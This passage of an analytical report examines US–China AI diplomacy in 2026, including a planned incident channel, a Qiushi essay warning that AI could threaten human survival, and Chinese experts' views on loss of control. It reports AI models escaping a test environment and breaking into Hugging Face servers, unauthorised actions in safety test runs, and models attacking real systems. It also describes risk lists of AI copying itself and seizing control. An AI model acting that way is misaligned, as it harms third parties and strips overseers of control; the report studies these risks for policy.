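The incident channel was also not yet working on November 10, more than six weeks after the agreement. In the English-language report of his speech, the two sides had "agreed to establish" it, and in Sputnik's they "are establishing" it (正在建立). EconoTimes noted a week later that neither side had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

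The hardest question is what should trigger an alert. Stan reported that the American proposal in September covered AI incidents that count as national security threats. Neither published text included that condition or defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other.

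If an AI agent that a Chinese company was testing escaped its restrictions and damaged computers at an American hospital, the company would have to notice and tell its government. An official would have to judge the failure serious enough to report, then reach an American who could act on the warning. Giving that warning would mean admitting a fault to a rival that might respond with sanctions. A narrow definition of a reportable failure would keep minor ones from flooding the channel, but it would also give officials an excuse to stay silent.

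Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Xiao Qian had raised much the same danger, that an accident could be mistaken for an attack. A channel could reduce that danger even if it carried very few messages, as long as both sides answered urgent ones quickly. Berkowitz reported that some have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". That comparison overstates how developed the channel was in November, when neither government had publicly named the people who would handle its messages.

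In a separate project, the two countries' armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's list. If an AI failure looked like a military attack, both sets of officials would need to know which communication line to use.

### Hopes and doubts in both countries

American analysts expected little from the agreement but saw some value in it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both governments wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which made aggressive joint action very difficult. Other analysts the network interviewed thought modest steps could lead to closer diplomatic ties as the technology spread. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in Washington,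 but reported that analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

*Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation after the Beijing summit, offered a harder American view. It concluded that strategic competition had not changed, and that future meetings would manage tensions, test commitments and limit risks without resolving the main conflicts. An incident channel fits that description quite well, since it requires neither side to change its aims.

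Scholars at Fudan University wrote in May that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI were promising, and that the Beijing summit had helped put the subject into a more pragmatic framework. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* said the agreement to talk could lead to "more substantive breakthroughs", but warned that much would depend on the agenda and on who took part. Both were writing before the governments had met. The September agreement settled little about either the agenda or the participants, but it created a channel that nobody had announced in May.

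The Chinese commentators Asia Times described in July were more sceptical. They expected Washington to keep tightening its controls on China's AI development whatever the two sides said to each other, and thought this would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. The November chip rule bore out the first part of that forecast within two months of the Washington agreement, though Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later.

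## The Qiushi essay of November 2026 and Chinese expert views on loss of control

On November 16, 2026, the day Washington issued its rule on rented computing power, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* printed a warning that AI might come to threaten human survival. Two months earlier, China's foreign ministry had dismissed a similar warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "fearmongering".

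The *Qiushi* warning is a single sentence in Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an essay in the journal's 22nd issue of the year. On November 27 the journal's website republished part of the essay under the title "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"

### An author without a post

The byline, Qing Yuan (青原), gives no post or institution. The political scientist Tsai Wen-hsuan explains in a newsletter of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, that such a name in Party newspapers often belongs to a writing group (写作组) that publishes the views of a department or leader. These names usually hint at the institution, as "Zhong Sheng" does in *People's Daily*. "Qing Yuan" gives no obvious hint, so the essay could be by the journal's own staff, an outside department or one person.

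It is therefore unclear how authoritative the essay is. *Qiushi* also publishes Xi's speeches, including the one for the Party's 105th anniversary, as Xinhua (2026) announced in July, but an essay with an unexplained byline does not have the same authority.

### From a moving target to human survival

Qing Yuan begins by arguing that governments are dealing with a technology that keeps changing, because AI systems can increasingly improve themselves. In this account, advanced agents, which plan and carry out tasks on their own, already show signs of continuing "self-evolution", and older assessment methods cannot predict what they will be able to do.

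The essay then turns to dangers that cross borders. In 2026, forged recordings of politicians stirred up opinion in several countries, and criminals used AI to attack water and electricity systems in some cities. Qing Yuan doesn't name the cities or the attackers. In war, automated command systems leave people less time to decide, so an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict.

Qing Yuan then introduces the famous sentence as "even more alarming". Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and major risks that threaten human survival might even appear. Only the first claim is about the present. Qing Yuan concludes that no country could contain such dangers alone.

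The translation of the essay's term, 智能爆发 (*zhìnéng bàofā*), matters because "intelligence explosion" has a specific meaning in AI research. It is a feedback loop in which an AI system that is good enough at AI research builds a better one, which builds a better one still, faster each time. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blogger's survey of Chinese views, reports that some Chinese readers take the essay's term as the looser "intelligence burst", which could mean little more than rapid progress. Yu Huaxin, a columnist for Sina Finance, had used the more literal 智能爆炸 (*zhìnéng bàozhà*) in *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Existential risk and frontier AI research", 2026).

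"Explosion" is probably right. The essay has already described AI as improving itself, and the argument about intelligence explosions usually turns next to AI goals that diverge from human ones. Still, the looser word would make it somewhat easier for an official to back away from the claim.

Qing Yuan gives no example of a model breaking away, but readers would have remembered incidents from that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had escaped from a closed environment during a test of their hacking ability. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, apparently to find material about the test. Anthropic and Meta then reported incidents of their own. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute found unauthorised behaviour in 10 of 122 test runs with Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Cao's (2026) article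 in the Party newspaper *Guangming Daily*, *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱* ("When AI starts to 'cross the line', how can the international community strengthen its safety fences?").

### Blame and remedies

All of those models were American, yet Qing Yuan blames nobody in the sentence about human survival. Later, Qing Yuan attributes the weakness of international cooperation to "certain countries" (个别国家) that have issued repeated export controls, bypassed the UN to form small clubs, and ignored what the Global South wants. Qing Yuan doesn't name the United States here, but no other country fits the description nearly as well. Elsewhere, Qing Yuan lists the United States among the developed countries that put individual rights first, and says developing countries care more about a fair chance to develop.

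Qing Yuan argues that these policies have damaged trust between the major powers, leaving them hardly able to cooperate on military AI, open-source sharing or joint risk assessment. In this account, Washington's conduct prevents governments from dealing with the danger of AI systems together, but doesn't create that danger. Qing Yuan does not argue that a race between countries or companies leads developers to neglect safety, although that would have been an obvious criticism of the Trump administration.

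An earlier article on the journal's website did make such a criticism. Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), published after the Hugging Face incident, said that the United States let the market lead and paid little attention to safety, which could cause AI to get out of control. It cited the incident as proof. The November essay may be more discreet because it appeared in the printed journal, three days before Xi was due to meet Trump.

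Qing Yuan bases the essay's remedies on four points from Xi's July speech in Shanghai, including openness and keeping AI safe and controllable. He or she wants more research on tools that detect risks and trace software flaws, and wants governments to share those tools. The essay also says that countries should draw safety "red lines" but leave companies room to experiment, and that nobody should impose a single model of regulation. It calls on countries to set up early-warning and emergency systems and to oppose the overstretching of national security.

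Because the rival camps can't agree on everything soon, the author then proposes that they first work together on the easy subjects of climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. The UN and WAICO would both have important roles.

These are modest remedies for a danger to human survival. Qing Yuan doesn't propose slowing development, and doesn't say what a red line would forbid or who would enforce it. Cooperation on flood warnings might well improve relations, but it would not help anyone stop a self-improving model. Qing Yuan also leaves out the dialogue and incident channel that Beijing and Washington agreed on in September, which deal with AI risk more directly than anything in the essay. The essay may have been finished too early to include them, or Qing Yuan may have preferred to keep the focus on the UN and WAICO.

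### How strong the language was

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Existential risk usually means the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's future. Earlier Chinese texts generally used weaker language or appeared in less authoritative outlets.

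China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 has much greater authority because it states government policy. But its opening mentions only "unpredictable risks and complex challenges", a phrase broad enough to cover both biased hiring software and war.

In September 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee had already described a risk at least as alarming as the one in the *Qiushi* sentence. Its AI Safety Governance Framework listed the possibility that future AI systems would acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from humans. But this was one entry in a technical body's long list of risks, and such lists are meant to include remote possibilities.

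Zhong Yan's July article is the closest comparison to Qing Yuan's essay. It opens by declaring that what humanity had long feared had finally happened, and retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the whole planet into paper clips because that is its only goal. But Zhong Yan attributes the most frightening claims to other people. The article cites Geoffrey Hinton for a 10–20% chance of complete loss of control, meaning that humans could no longer correct or stop AI systems, and Elon Musk for the threat to survival. It also cites a sceptic, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Qing Yuan cites no foreign experts and states the danger directly.

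Sheehan's judgement therefore holds up well, as long as it keeps the qualifier "so authoritative an outlet". Chinese officials were already familiar with the idea before November 2026. *People's Daily* had published a January conversation about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and head of an AI safety institute in Beijing. The change was that the Party's main theory journal now ran an essay presenting the danger as its author's own view.

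### Experts who treat loss of control as a shared danger

Some Chinese specialists had drawn a similar conclusion from the summer's incidents, usually in calmer terms. Shao Pengming, who heads an institute for technology strategy and security at Shenzhen Technology University, told Cao that models could now find a weakness, choose a tool, break through a restriction and look for the next target without step-by-step instructions, but that the barriers around them had not improved to match. Shao saw this as the important issue, rather than whether AI had "suddenly lost control".

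Shao was especially worried that an escape could damage relations between governments. If a model breaks into a foreign laboratory, the developer, the tester and the user may all share responsibility, and existing rules don't settle which of them should answer for it. Investigators of an ordinary cyberattack look for the intention behind it, but a break-in by a model may involve no human intention. Like Xiao Qian, Shao feared that the victim's government would mistake an accident for an attack.

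Hu Naying works on AI safety at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. In *Xinhua Daily Telegraph*'s *AI越界警示* (2026) ("A warning from AI that crosses the line"), Hu wrote that the incidents did not prove that AI was generally out of control, let alone conscious. But Hu added that when CAICT tried to reproduce them, some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain test conditions. Hu doesn't name the models.

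Hu traces the problem to several failures by developers. They reward a model for finishing a task without checking closely enough how it finished. They write "do not go online" in its instructions when they should disconnect it from the network. They also test it only once, although its abilities may change with every update or new tool. Hu recommends independent testing before the release of highly autonomous models, and admits that China's methods for assessing such abilities and monitoring models after release still need work. Hu's advice is more useful to an engineer than anything in the *Qiushi* essay, though it addresses today's systems rather than an intelligence explosion.

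A few texts go further. An expert interviewed by *China Daily* warned that nobody could know whether a superintelligence would be "super-altruistic" or "super-malevolent". The Macau Post Daily reprinted the article as *Superintelligence development*, with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". Yu, the Sina Finance columnist, wrote that AI's ability to improve itself was developing roughly as forecast, while safety measures lagged badly behind.

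These writers seldom argue that the rivalry between China and America itself makes AI more dangerous. Cao comes closest, writing that companies in a very expensive race cannot be neutral testers of their own products, but that criticism is about competition between businesses and would apply to Chinese laboratories too. Shao argues that the rivalry would make an accident harder to manage, not that it would cause one.

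### Hype, or a pretext for controls

Other Chinese writers think the Americans exaggerate. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order that required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to define the new term. Jiang Yuhao, a policy scholar, responded that a new name would not fix the technology's economic weaknesses, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Jiang wrote that companies had spent enormous sums, but productivity gains remained concentrated among software developers and data-centre operators.

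Jiang also cited Polanyi's paradox, which holds that people know more than they can explain. By this reasoning, a machine trained on explicit information won't learn the skills that a carpenter has but can't write down. Jiang concluded that current models are limited to explicit, highly repetitive work. The economic point is partly persuasive, since businesses often take years to reorganise around a new technology. But the claim about limits is hard to reconcile with models that discovered an unknown software flaw and planned their own way into another company's servers.

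A more political criticism concerns motives. In He (2026), *AI失控，反噬开始* ("AI out of control, the backlash begins"), an article for the magazine *Nanfengchuang*, He Yi argues that American companies spread fear of an AI apocalypse and then present themselves as the only people fit to control the technology. He Yi considers the danger real and argues that the July escape showed these companies could not control their own models. In the title of an October article on the change of name, Mei Yang argued that the United States was turning AI into a project of national strategic competition.

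Official Chinese commentary took up the argument about motives in September. Amodei's essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", called for slower AI development, but also for tighter chip controls on China and a crackdown on distillation, so that American laboratories could keep their lead while they slowed down. *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script". *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) points out that the official replies dealt overwhelmingly with Amodei's remarks about China and only lightly with the idea of slowing down. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, the columnist Thorbecke (2026) reported that Beijing saw the calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back.

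This helps to explain how the foreign ministry could talk of fearmongering in September and *Qiushi* could write about human survival in November. Amodei had combined a warning about AI with a plan to restrict China, and Beijing rejected the plan. The ministry could have separated the two, but the word "fearmongering" made it sound as if it rejected both. Anthropic would profit from tighter controls on its Chinese competitors whether or not its models were dangerous, so its self-interest does not show that the warning was wrong.

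Outside official statements, Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism more often than rejection. Some Chinese critics doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. In private, some influential members of China's AI policy community said they were increasingly concerned about the most advanced systems and interested in slowing down as one possible response. Private remarks are weak evidence of what the government will do, but people inside the system have little reason to invent a fear that could make them look sympathetic to an American proposal.

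### The fear of falling behind

Many Chinese experts consider AI less dangerous than not having it. "Not developing is itself the greatest insecurity," Xiao Qian of Tsinghua told *Guangming Daily* in August. She added that development could not last if a serious accident destroyed public trust, so she sees safety partly as a condition of progress. A strict safety campaigner would first ask whether a system was safe enough to build.

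The historical explanation for this attitude is that China industrialised late. The Ideas Letter's *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists* connects popular enthusiasm for AI with memories of the century in which stronger industrial powers humiliated China. On this view, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's wish to make Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology recalled the Opium Wars. People who remember this history are unlikely to see slowing down as the cautious choice.

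These experts don't agree on what the race is about. Zhou Li wrote in a September 2026 essay for a Beijing reading society that countries are competing fiercely for a commanding position in AI and that the gap between China and America is closing. Zhou's evidence includes an independent ranking of 189 models that put Moonshot's Kimi K3 fourth. Zhou also writes about cheap electricity and open-weight models, and describes a contest for industrial strength rather than a race to build a machine that surpasses humanity. Xue Lan, by contrast, told his audience on Capitol Hill in April that "race" was the wrong word for relations between the two countries.

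The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) describes a growing argument among Chinese technologists, officials and researchers that large language models are not the best strategic path to an AI-driven future. It calls the argument "self-serving", since China's language models trailed America's. If Chinese leaders believe it, the American picture of two countries racing to superintelligence is wrong about China.

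Chinese companies are nevertheless working on the mechanism that Qing Yuan warned about, AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has described self-improving AI as "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. His impression is that Chinese companies expect AI to reach roughly human level but mostly don't expect superintelligence. There can be a race to superintelligence even if some participants don't expect to reach it, as long as several laboratories keep making systems better at building their successors.

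### A policy view or an opening for debate

The first reason to read the *Qiushi* essay as policy is its timing. It came out less than two weeks after China's planning agency promised safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, and just before a summit at which both governments expected to discuss AI. The day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs notes, although the Chinese record of the meeting gives few details. An authoritative article about the danger would have helped prepare officials for such an agreement.

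The website's treatment of the essay also suggests official approval. On November 27 it repeated the passage on human survival in full, though the editors had had eleven days to drop it quietly if it was a mistake. A companion extract carried the remedies. Neither extract includes the passage that blames "certain countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs, but the second still objects to stretching the concept of national security. The editors may have thought the accusation less useful after Shenzhen, or they may only have wanted two short articles.

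*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Beijing's balance between control and growth shifts with how it judges its own technological and economic position. This longer-term pattern could explain why the Party would allow such language in 2026. A government that feels far behind tends to worry about catching up, but with Chinese models near the frontier, officials may feel freer to discuss risk.

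The case against giving the frightening sentence much weight is that it has no policy attached to it. The essay's remedies largely repeat what Xi had said in July, and his position that AI must stay under human control doesn't depend on believing in an intelligence explosion. The author's identity is unknown, and the sentence repeatedly uses the word "might". jacquesthibs also raises the possibility that readers will take it as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a September column, judged that Beijing was less afraid of rogue AI than of people using AI to tear society apart, and much of Qing Yuan's discussion of risk is about forgery, cyberattacks and war.

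The two readings fit different parts of the essay. Its remedies are existing policy, but its account of the danger goes beyond anything Xi was reported to have said in Shanghai, Washington or Shenzhen. The essay's most likely effect is to make it easier for others to write about AI escaping human control. After November 16, a Chinese official or scholar could cite the Party's own journal on the subject instead of Hinton or Musk, and would be harder to accuse of repeating an American scare story.
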